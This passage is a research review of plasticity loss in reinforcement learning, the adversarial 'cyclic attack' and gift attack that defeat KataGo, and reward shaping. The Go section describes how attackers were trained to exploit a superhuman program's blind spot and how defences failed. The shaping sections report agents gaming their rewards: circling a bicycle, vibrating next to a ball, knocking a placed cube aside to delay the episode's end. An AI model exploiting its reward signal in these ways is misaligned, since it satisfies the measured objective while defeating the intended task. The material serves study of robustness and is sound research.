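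In a more extreme test, an agent collected 100 steps of experience and updated its network on them 100,000 times before normal training resumed. It still had not recovered after almost a million more steps. Nikishin and colleagues call this tendency to overfit early experience, at the expense of later learning, the *primacy bias*.

Their remedy is to reset some or all of the network to random values at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised SAC's average score from 501 to 656, and that of DrQ, a method that learns from images, from 569 to 762. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's performance. They did little for agents that were already learning well, whose scores dropped briefly after each reset and then recovered. Emptying the buffer as well badly hurt performance, so the resets worked because the new network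 could relearn from old experience.

Overfitting to early data may not be the whole explanation. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a shift towards causes that researchers can measure inside the network, such as inactive units and growing weights. Timing seems to matter, since Bordne and Biedenkapp found that plasticity fell most at the start of training and less after each successive reset.

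A technique called plasticity injection can also separate a stiff network from poor exploration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) proposes it partly for this purpose. The experimenter freezes the last part of the network, h, and adds two identical new copies of that part with random parameters. Only one of them can learn, and the output becomes

$$h_{\text{old}}(z) + h_{\text{new}}(z) - h_{\text{copy}}(z),$$

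where z is the output of the earlier layers. At first the new parts cancel out, so the agent behaves exactly as before. If it then starts to improve, the old network was probably holding it back, because the injection didn't directly change how the agent explored. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used this method on two running tasks and concluded that the main problem was the critic rather than the network that chooses actions.

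### Networks that wear out

A network trained on a long series of tasks can lose plasticity even when exploration plays no part. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two kinds of photograph, then another two, and so on for thousands of tasks of similar difficulty. Accuracy reached up to 88% on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th the networks did little better than a linear classifier, and some did worse.

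In another test, the experimenters added 100 classes of image to the training data, five at a time. Earlier training at first helped the network do better than one trained from scratch on the same images, but the network fell behind after 40 classes and finished 5% less accurate.

Dohare and colleagues also used PPO to train a simulated ant to walk, changing the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The agent did well until the first change and then progressively worse. It also deteriorated when the friction stayed constant. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every attempt. Researchers typically stop such experiments at about 3 million steps, so they would miss the collapse.

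Many units in these networks had become dormant. A unit of the most common type outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every input to the network, the unit's gradient is also zero, so training can no longer change its incoming weights. The weights in the ant's network also kept growing, and the remaining units became more alike. Part of the decline came from Adam, the standard procedure for applying updates, because its default settings sometimes allowed sudden large changes. Better settings made the ant's decline less severe but didn't stop it.

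Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, resets only the least-used units, a few at a time. In the last layer of one image network, it replaced one of 512 units about every 200 updates. Combined with a mild penalty on large weights, it kept the ant improving for all 50 million steps at constant friction. Resetting the whole network would work poorly here because PPO keeps no large store of experience for retraining a new one.

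Partial resets can also preserve useful learning. On the 5,000th photograph task, a network trained with continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the data, while a newly initialized network needed about 125.

Even resetting single units can destabilise an agent over a long enough run. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, trained a similar ant for 400 million steps, changing the friction every 20 million. They counted a collapse whenever the score fell by at least 8,000 and stayed down for 4 million steps. Their method moves each unit only part of the way back towards random values, and moves little-used units furthest. It had no collapses in 15 runs, while every other method had at least one. With a threshold of 4,000, ordinary Adam and every method that fully reset units collapsed in more than 40% of runs. With a threshold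 of 10,000, two of the full-reset methods also had no collapses, but perhaps only because their scores never rose high enough to fall that far.

### A bad effect on one particular task

A network's loss of the ability to learn can't explain every failure on a second task. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024), in *Reset & Distill*, trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks in turn, for 3 million steps each: sweeping an object into a hole, pushing one past a wall, and closing a window. Fresh SAC and PPO agents learned the pushing and window tasks well, but after training on the sweeping task, both kinds completely failed to learn the pushing task.

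But the agents then did much better at closing the window, which is hard to explain if their networks had lost the general ability to learn. Measurements inside the networks were also mixed, with many units dormant but the weights still changing a good deal. Four techniques designed to preserve plasticity still left the agents far less successful at the pushing task than a fresh agent.

Ahn and colleagues call this *negative transfer*, meaning that an agent does worse on a task than it would have without the earlier training. They tested 39 pairs of tasks, running each pair ten times with SAC and ten times with PPO. A fresh agent could learn any one of the tasks. The harm varied greatly between pairs and was generally worse with PPO. With SAC, pushing tasks did little harm to the task that followed but were hard to learn second, while tasks involving plates rarely caused harm or were affected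 by it.

Longer sequences allowed Ahn and colleagues to measure negative transfer and overwriting separately. The table gives results for a sequence chosen because its tasks interfere strongly. The middle columns compare success on each new task with that of a fresh agent, and the last two show how much success on earlier tasks the agent had lost by the end, all in percentage points:

| Method | New tasks, SAC | New tasks, PPO | Loss on old tasks, SAC | Loss on old tasks, PPO |
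|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | −50.0 | −62.4 | 50.4 | 33.1 |
| Imitating earlier policies | −51.3 | −60.8 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Reset and distil | −4.1 | +2.5 | 0.8 | 2.9 |

Imitating the earlier policies during further training almost eliminated overwriting but did not improve performance on new tasks, so the two problems are largely separate. PPO's performance fell less under ordinary training, but it had learned fewer of the tasks in the first place, so the smaller drop isn't evidence of better retention.

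Reset and distil uses two networks. One starts from scratch on each task, and the other then learns to imitate it while also training on a small sample of decisions from earlier tasks. In a related test, the experimenters reset the learner but gave it features from a network trained on the sweeping task. The learner still did poorly at pushing, so the old knowledge itself seems to have been harmful.

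Poor exploration may still be part of the explanation. An arm that has learned to sweep may rarely try the movements that pushing requires, and a reset would make its behaviour more random as well as giving it a fresh network. Training a fresh network on the failed agent's experience, as Nikishin and colleagues did, would help show how much exploration matters. Poor exploration and loss of plasticity may also interact. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the spread of a PPO policy's actions affects how much plasticity its network loses.

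Starting afresh also gives up any help that earlier training could have provided. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) tries to keep that help by storing varied policies for later reuse instead of continually changing one network. Over 20 runs, this approach learned more of the tasks than single-network methods and regained old skills faster. Some of the difficulty with later tasks may therefore come from keeping only one way of doing the earlier ones.

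## Superhuman Go programs that lose to a simple strategy

KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go better than any human, shows that a trained policy can fail without any change to its task. In 2022 researchers found a strategy that beats KataGo in almost every game, even though a novice can defeat that strategy. KataGo had trained with the same rules and board, but not against this opponent.

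In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board.

### How a program trains against itself

KataGo learns by *self-play*, meaning it trains on games it plays against itself. Its network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then tries promising moves and likely replies, using the network to judge the resulting positions. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

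The network plays better with search than without it, so training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search prefers and the winner of each game. The improved network then makes the next round of search stronger. David Wu, who created KataGo, describes this feedback loop in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

In self-play, a program that finds a weakness in its own play can win by exploiting it, and then has to learn a defence. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, training can miss weaknesses, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions and both sides rely on the same network. If the network wrongly rates some kind of group as safe, the program fails to defend such groups when it owns them and fails to attack them when its opponent does, so few games expose the mistake.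 The maze agents trained by Suau and colleagues had a similar problem, because their fixed routes no longer produced the cases that would have corrected them.

KataGo is clearly very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* (Son, 2026) reports that Shin had said "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" and that he lost the first game. He won the other two, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

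### An opponent trained to beat one program

An *adversarial policy* is trained to make a particular opponent play badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained one in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started as a random network and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required querying the network but not seeing its parameters. A random network has almost no chance against a strong one, so training began against early versions of KataGo and moved on to later ones, then to versions with more search.

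The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by exploiting a technicality in the scoring. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game under rules that gave KataGo nothing for areas where enemy stones remained. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against this version, and it found a much more serious weakness.

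In the new strategy, the *cyclic attack*, the adversary starts with a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside, then fills its last liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo has plenty of time to prevent this, for instance by capturing the small group inside the ring. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the adversary spent more than 100 moves on the encirclement, and KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189. Even a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving moves. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

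The table shows how often the adversary beat the ordinary version of KataGo, without the ban on early passing:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer. In ten positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to win with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them when given 500,000. But the adversary had also trained against deeper search and learned to set traps that take more moves to close. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

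Against other opponents, the adversary is a very weak player. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level, and a novice on the research team beat it comfortably. In those games it still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, which may have handicapped it slightly. Since KataGo beats professionals and novices beat the adversary, the adversary must defeat KataGo by exploiting a specific flaw rather than by playing better Go.

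Two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, share KataGo's flaw. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

A person could adapt the attack better than the adversary could. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on a public server, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would almost never lose.

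### What the win rates measure

The adversary's training selected for whatever made KataGo lose, so its win rate says little about how often KataGo fails in ordinary play. Let u(π, σ) be the chance that KataGo's policy π beats an opponent σ. Ordinary strength is an average over the opponents KataGo usually meets, whose distribution is D, while the adversary approximates the worst case:

$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim D}\,[u(\pi,\sigma)], \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma).$$

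If the players take each colour equally often, a perfect player wins at least half of its games against anyone. KataGo's worst-case win rate at 4,096 visits is at most 2.7%, so it is far from perfect. It can still be superhuman on average, because ordinary opponents don't try to build rings. In a 2023 comment on the essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer estimated that large rings whose safety is in question occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. Even if KataGo lost all of those games, its overall win rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

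This also helps explain why the flaw went unnoticed for so long. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the flaw before they did. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Average performance is a safe guide only while opponents aren't looking for such weaknesses, and KataGo's usual record didn't protect it once Pelrine had learned the attack.

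The win rates don't show that KataGo is more exploitable than a person. Nobody can train an adversary against a frozen copy of a human champion, so we don't know how badly a champion would do against one. The kind of mistake KataGo makes is better evidence of brittleness than the number of games it loses. It overlooks a danger that ordinary players can see and avoid, in a position that the normal rules allow.

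### Three attempts to close the gap

A known weakness in a game with fixed rules should be easier to fix than most. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each defended program.

The first defence was to train KataGo on hand-made positions. From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions that contained rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. After a year of this training, KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but new attackers still beat it. Some used rings of a slightly different shape. Another used the *gift attack*, in which KataGo gives away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier position stops it from recapturing. Wu's team added examples of these attacks to the training positions, but another attacker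 then won with larger, oblong rings.

The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained to beat the new KataGo. With a modest amount of search, the final version lost only a few percent of its games against all the earlier adversaries. But it lost to the ninth adversary, which had trained against it, and to a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. The new attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096, so the defence gave partial protection. It may also have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the final version lost 66% of its games against the original.

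The third defence replaced KataGo's network, which is mainly *convolutional*, meaning that most of its layers combine information from neighbouring points. This might make a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a program with a vision transformer, in which each layer can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reached the level of the best humans when it used 32,768 visits. At 512 visits it lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary, but once the adversary had been trained further, it won 78% of games even when the program used 65,536 visits.

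| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
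| Nine rounds | Ring, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is high because the transformer program had little training and the attacker's total includes the computing used to train the original adversary. The extra training against the transformer took less computing than the transformer's own training.

Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that doesn't depend on win rates. They call a system *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point and, without hindsight, consistently and deliberately do much better. All three defended programs fail this test, because an amateur can counter the attacks almost every time.

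In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Training against a much larger collection of attacks might therefore work, if researchers could generate those attacks efficiently enough.

### Self-play, the network or the training data

The transformer also loses, so convolution can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues name self-play as another likely cause. A program that only plays against an equally strong opponent that judges positions the same way may explore too little to discover its own errors.

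A later experiment suggests that the flaw can arise without self-play. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks to imitate a million games between strong human players, with no reinforcement learning. Both then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and in 23.91% against the network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers.

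The games began with a ring in place, so they don't show whether the adversary could have led these networks to form one. They do show that a network trained only on human games can misjudge rings. The type of network matters too, because both had trained on the same games. But nobody trained a new attacker against the mixed network, and the pure transformer had also looked fairly safe before someone trained one against it.

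Large rings are rare in both the human games and the self-play games. Wu suggests that a network learns to count a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information can return to where it started, so the network might count the same liberties twice. Because such a rule works in more than 99.9% of games, training would do very little to replace it.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the idea that the ring itself misleads the network. They changed a single stone to break a ring, without changing which groups were alive or what the best moves were. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

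Rarity can't fully explain the weakness, though, because KataGo still lost to new kinds of ring after extensive practice with old ones. Wu told Go Magic that people usually grasp the idea after a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of many different combinations. The added positions have corrected the vast majority of KataGo's known misjudgements, but Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved.

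Reinforcement training is therefore probably not the root cause of this weakness, although self-play determines which positions a program learns from. A direct test would be to train a program by reinforcement against a varied population of opponents, including some trained specifically to beat it. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods of this kind but did not try them.

In July 2026 the KataGo project released its first official version that supports transformers, which it describes as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. In August it began moving its self-play training to them. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against the cyclic attack.

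## Agents guided by intermediate rewards

Every game of Go ends with a winner, so KataGo had a result to learn from after each game. An agent learning to ride a bicycle to a distant point may never arrive by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) faced this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where an agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen (2016) uses this result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* to show how extra rewards can go wrong.

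Suppose one loop takes ten steps, five that bring the bicycle closer to the goal and five that take it further away. Each step closer earns +1 and each step away earns 0, so a loop earns 5, and the agent can repeat it forever. Riding straight to the goal earns reward twice as fast, but the reward stops on arrival. If the goal is 50 steps away and reaching it earns another 10, the direct ride earns 60 in total. An agent that circles instead earns 60 in 12 loops, and more with each further loop.

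Engineers add such intermediate rewards, a practice called *reward shaping*, because a reward for the finished task alone is often too rare to learn from. If success takes 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until the first success, every attempt earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer any action. Shaping isn't always necessary. About 20 years after the circling bicycle, Le and Chung used newer methods to train a single agent to balance and reach the goal without shaping.

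Other shaped rewards have failed in similar ways. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) mentions a football-playing robot that received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning* (Anca, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot arm that had to stack three cubes. It received bonuses for moving its gripper towards the cubes, moving the cubes towards their targets and placing each one. At one stage of training, the arm placed the first cube correctly and then pushed it aside with the second. This delayed the end of the attempt, and with it the low rewards at the start of a new one. When the experimenters made the bonus for placing cubes too large, the arm threw the cubes towards their targets without building a tower.

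### A bonus that can't pay for going in circles

The circling bicycle profited because moving away cost less than moving closer earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, such as minus the number of steps left to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

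$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ.

At γ = 1 the bonus is the change in potential. Each of the five steps toward the goal gives +1 and each of the five steps away now gives −1, so the bonuses around the loop add up to zero.

The general result is that this bonus never changes which policies are best. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, and so on to s_N:

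$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr]+\bigl[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\bigr]+\dots+\bigl[\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})\bigr]$$

$$=\;\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If the attempt goes on for ever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero. If the attempt ends, the designer can set the final potential to zero. Either way the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did. The same sum works from any state, so for every policy

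$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s),$$

where Q′ is the value of an action with the bonus included. All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best one stays the best. As Klassen notes, nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

Suppose the bicycle agent's rewards are discounted with γ = 0.99. Under the original bonus of +1 for each step closer, an agent one step from the goal does better to turn round and circle for ever unless the goal is worth more than about 48. Under the potential-based bonus, an agent that starts 50 steps away collects bonuses with a discounted total of exactly 50 whether it rides straight to the goal or circles for ever, so any positive reward at the goal makes arriving the better choice.

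The final potential matters in practice because researchers often stop attempts after a fixed time. Suppose each attempt lasts ten steps and starts 50 steps from the goal. At γ = 1, an agent that heads for the goal ends 40 steps away and collects a bonus of 10, while one that circles collects no bonus. If the circling agent could pick up a real reward of 5, the larger bonus would still teach it to give up that reward and head for a goal it has no time to reach. Forbes and colleagues describe a remedy that Grzes published in 2017, which is to count the potential as zero whenever an attempt ends, wherever the agent is. Both agents then collect a total bonus of 50, so their totals differ only by the real reward they collect.

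Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the reward, any change that doesn't have this form can make a worse policy score best in some task, unless the designer knows more about how the task works. Other bonuses don't always do harm, though. A designer who gives +1 for each step closer to the goal may still get a good policy if the reward for reaching the goal is large enough.

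### The same best policies, found by a different route

Shaping can therefore narrow a policy in two ways. A badly chosen bonus can make circling more rewarding than reaching the goal, and then even a perfect learner will circle. A potential-based bonus prevents this, but it can still lead the learner to one of several equally good policies, or to a poor policy from which it never recovers, because the theorem covers only which policies are best, not which one a learner will find.

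The paper's equations imply that the second effect must come from how learners estimate advantages. The bonus lowers Q(s,a) and V(s) by the same Φ(s), so the advantage of every action stays the same. A learner with the exact advantages would make identical policy-gradient updates with and without the bonus. Real learners have to estimate the advantages, and the bonus changes those estimates. If a learner has no value estimate and updates on the total reward G alone, then at γ = 1 the bonus turns G into G − Φ(s). The potential then acts as a baseline, and Chung and colleagues had shown that a baseline can affect which option a learner settles on.

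*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that, for methods that learn estimates of Q, the bonus produces the same updates as adding the potential to the agent's starting estimates. The bonus therefore acts as an initial estimate of which states are promising. Experience can correct that estimate, but only if the agent keeps trying the alternatives.

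The forked corridor shows how this could produce stereotypy. Suppose the designer wrongly believes the upper passage is shorter and gives it a potential of 0.5, with a potential of 0 for every other state. At γ = 1, entering the upper passage adds 0.5 to the agent's reward and leaving it at the far end subtracts 0.5, so both passages still yield 1 in total. An agent whose estimates start at zero receives the extra 0.5 after a single step. Its estimate for taking the lower passage stays at zero until it has walked to the end of that passage and several updates have carried the reward back to the fork. An agent that mostly takes the action with the highest estimate will soon go up almost every time. It then collects full reward and has little reason to try the other way, much like Schwartz's students who kept to one winning key-press sequence.

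The same mechanism can broaden an agent's experience. If the reward lies at the end of a long route that the agent would never complete by chance, a potential that rises along the route leads the agent there, and it visits states it would otherwise have missed. Whether a bonus widens or narrows exploration depends on how well the designer's idea of progress fits the task.

An experiment in Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, confirms that rewards with the same best policies can train different ones. The researchers took the standard reward for a simulated two-legged walker and trained a network to find a potential-based bonus hidden inside it, meaning a part they could subtract without changing how the reward ranks policies. They then trained PPO agents with all, some or none of that part put back. During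 training they also disturbed the rewards so that walking backwards could pay, and afterwards they scored every agent on the original reward:

| Share of the bonus put back | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −188 |
| 25% | −197 |
| 50% | −207 |
| 75% | −252 |
| All (the original reward) | −260 |

The uncertainty on each score is between 9 and 19 points, so the difference between the first row and the last is probably real, although in theory there should be none. All five agents failed at the task, whereas similar agents with undisturbed rewards scored around 2,900 to 3,400. The table therefore compares degrees of failure, and we can't tell from it whether the bonus changed the agents' exploration or just made their value estimates less accurate.

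Liu and colleagues also ran a test closer to transfer. They trained a simulated arm to reach for a target, then moved the target without further training. Agents trained on the stripped-down reward scored higher at each distance than those trained on the full one. They also scored higher on the unmoved target, averaging −4.9 against −6.0, so some of their lead came from learning the original task better.

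### Studies that measured only training

Most research on shaping is about whether it speeds up learning. Ng and colleagues tested their bonus on a square grid where the agent started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one, with a penalty of 1 per step. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps still needed. This is close to the value of each state under the best policy. A potential equal to that value would be ideal, because every state would then have a shaped value of zero and the agent would have no long-range consequences left to learn. The bonus sped up learning, but they tested the agent on the grid where it had trained, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy would work elsewhere.

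On a much harder task involving a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that learning was only marginally faster with potential-based bonuses than with ordinary ones. The potential-based bonuses tolerated changes of scale much better, so a designer who makes them too large or too small does less damage. This robustness to the designer's mistakes is not evidence of how well the finished policy copes with a changed task.

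Forbes and colleagues applied the idea to curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching states it can't yet predict. Such bonuses can backfire, as when one agent got stuck in front of a screen that flashed random images. Forbes and colleagues converted the bonuses into a potential-based form. In two small environments, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, the conversion kept agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training. Again, the agents were tested in the environments where they had trained.

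The cube-stacking study also shows that bonuses may not be enough for an agent to learn even its training task. With all its bonuses switched on from the start, the arm had learned nothing useful after 30 billion steps. It reached 90% accuracy after 21.5 billion steps when Anca and colleagues rewarded it for one cube at first, then two, then three, and changed the stacking order at random between attempts. An earlier version used a fixed order and hid the cubes that didn't yet count. When the second cube appeared, that arm could no longer place even the first.

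The successful arm was still brittle in one respect. If its tower fell over, the arm carried on as though the cubes were still in place. The bonuses may not be responsible, because no arm trained without them could build a tower at all. The arm may just have had too little practice with fallen towers, as the simulated runners had with each other's postures.

### A defender that meets a new opponent

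In *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, Kliem and Dasgupta (2023) measured training speed and transfer in a simulated game of capture the flag between two boats. The defender has to tag the attacker before it takes the defender's flag, without leaving a field of 160 by 80 metres. The easy attacker follows the same path back and forth without dodging, while the hard one steers around the defender. The defender received a reward of 100 for tagging the attacker before it reached the flag and a penalty of 100 for leaving the field. The shaped versions of this reward added a small penalty near the boundary, a bonus for getting close to the attacker, or both.

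Against the easy attacker, a DQN defender reached its best result sooner with shaping, after 50,000 steps with both bonuses compared with 400,000 without shaping. At 50,000 steps, the shaped defender tagged the attacker 11 times and never lost the flag. But that figure comes from picking the best of several checkpoints, and the defender hadn't yet settled on good play. At the next four checkpoints, the attacker took the flag between four and seven times.

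Kliem and Dasgupta then trained PPO defenders against one attacker and tested them against the other. The defenders' scores fell sharply, and shaping made very little difference, which gives almost no support to the idea that shaping makes a policy broader. DQN defenders trained against the easy attacker also did much worse against the hard one. None of these defenders had practised against the new attacker.

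The results were better when the defender trained against both attackers. When each attempt used one of the two at random, the unshaped defender hadn't settled on a policy after 800,000 steps, while the shaped one learned to handle both. When the defender met first one attacker and then the other, the unshaped version lost its skill against the first, while the shaped version kept it. The boundary is in the same place whoever is attacking, so a penalty that repeatedly signals its location could help preserve what the defender has learned about it. Shaping seems to have helped the defender learn and keep two skills it had practised, which is useful but a weaker result than transfer to a new opponent.

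Stronger shaping could make a defender narrower. When the bonus for approaching the attacker was three times as steep, the DQN defender learned to wait on the easy attacker's path, just short of the border, and tag it as soon as it crossed. This policy works well against an opponent that never changes its route, but Kliem and Dasgupta report that steeper bonuses led to worse play against the hard attacker.

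A further bonus rewarded the defender for saving energy by staying still or holding its course. Against the hard attacker, the defender learned to sit beside its own flag, let the attacker take it and tag the attacker on the way out. This lowered the defender's score by 50 to 60%. A potential-based bonus couldn't have changed the best policy like this. Kliem and Dasgupta say they follow Ng and colleagues, but their formulas reward the current distance or action rather than a change in potential, so the theorem's guarantee probably doesn't cover them.

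### Bonuses tuned to one learner

The bonuses also needed different settings for different learning methods. Combining the two main bonuses made the defender chase the hard attacker out of bounds. To fix this, the boundary penalty needed about twice the weight of the chasing bonus with PPO and about eight times with DQN.

Designers usually adjust a shaped reward until their own agent learns well from it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) found that this can overfit the reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that a different algorithm does better with some other reward. They saw the same overfitting when they watched experienced practitioners design rewards. The reward fails to transfer in these cases, but the policy may be fine. This makes studies of shaping harder to interpret, because an experiment with one algorithm can't separate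 the effect of shaping in general from the effect of a bonus that happens to suit that algorithm.

### Shaping the world instead of the reward

In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) made the training environment easier without changing the reward, a method they call *environment shaping*. In one of their grid worlds, the agent has to pick up an axe and catch a deer. It earns 100 for each completed hunt and nothing for the steps in between. The deer normally run away, but in the easier version some of them walk towards the agent at first. Once it has caught those, only the difficult ones are left.

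The experimenters compared it with two kinds of reward shaping. One subtracted 0.01 from the agent's reward at each step for every square between it and the next item it needed, and gave a reward of 1 for picking that item up. The other gave a reward of 1 for the first pick-up only and subtracted 100 for dropping the item. Each agent trained in a single long run without being returned to a starting position. The experimenters then tested the agents on 100 new layouts of the original task, with no help of either kind, and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

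Environment shaping gave better results than reward shaping on every task. Agents trained with shaped rewards often failed in ways that matched their bonuses. One agent, rewarded for closeness, went up to the axe and then to the deer but touched neither. Another picked up the axe and stood still for the rest of the attempt. In a version with walls, agents with the distance bonus got stuck in corners, where the straight-line distance was short but walls blocked the way.

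The reward can't explain all of these failures. In an axe-making task, one agent picked up a piece of metal, then kept dropping it and picking it up again until time ran out. Only the first pick-up earned a reward, and every drop was supposed to incur a penalty of 100, so this behaviour was bad even by the standard of the shaped reward. The bonus was misleading, but the agent had apparently also learned badly.

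The comparison shows whether each agent learned the intended task or only the behavior its bonuses rewarded, which can't be determined from a training score that includes the bonuses. It doesn't show that environment shaping works better than a well-designed bonus, because neither of the two bonuses was potential-based. It also isn't a pure test of transfer. The layouts were new, but the agents that began with easy deer had to hunt difficult ones before training ended.

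Making the training world more changeable also improved test results, even when the changes did not help the agent during training. Objects appeared or creatures moved at random in training but not in the tests. In one comparison, success on the test layouts rose from 0% to 70%, and to 95% when the experimenters also returned the agent to a starting position between attempts. But a 50% chance of a random event at each step gave worse results than a 10% chance.

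Measurements on the axe-making task suggest why. An agent that acted at random took 908 steps on average to earn its first reward in the unchanging world, 657 when the other workers wandered about, and 407 when they came to help. The wandering also spread the agent's experience over a wider range of situations, roughly as random actions did for some agents in the Frozen T-Maze. It didn't require the designer to decide in advance what counts as progress.

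## Language models that keep fewer ways of solving a problem

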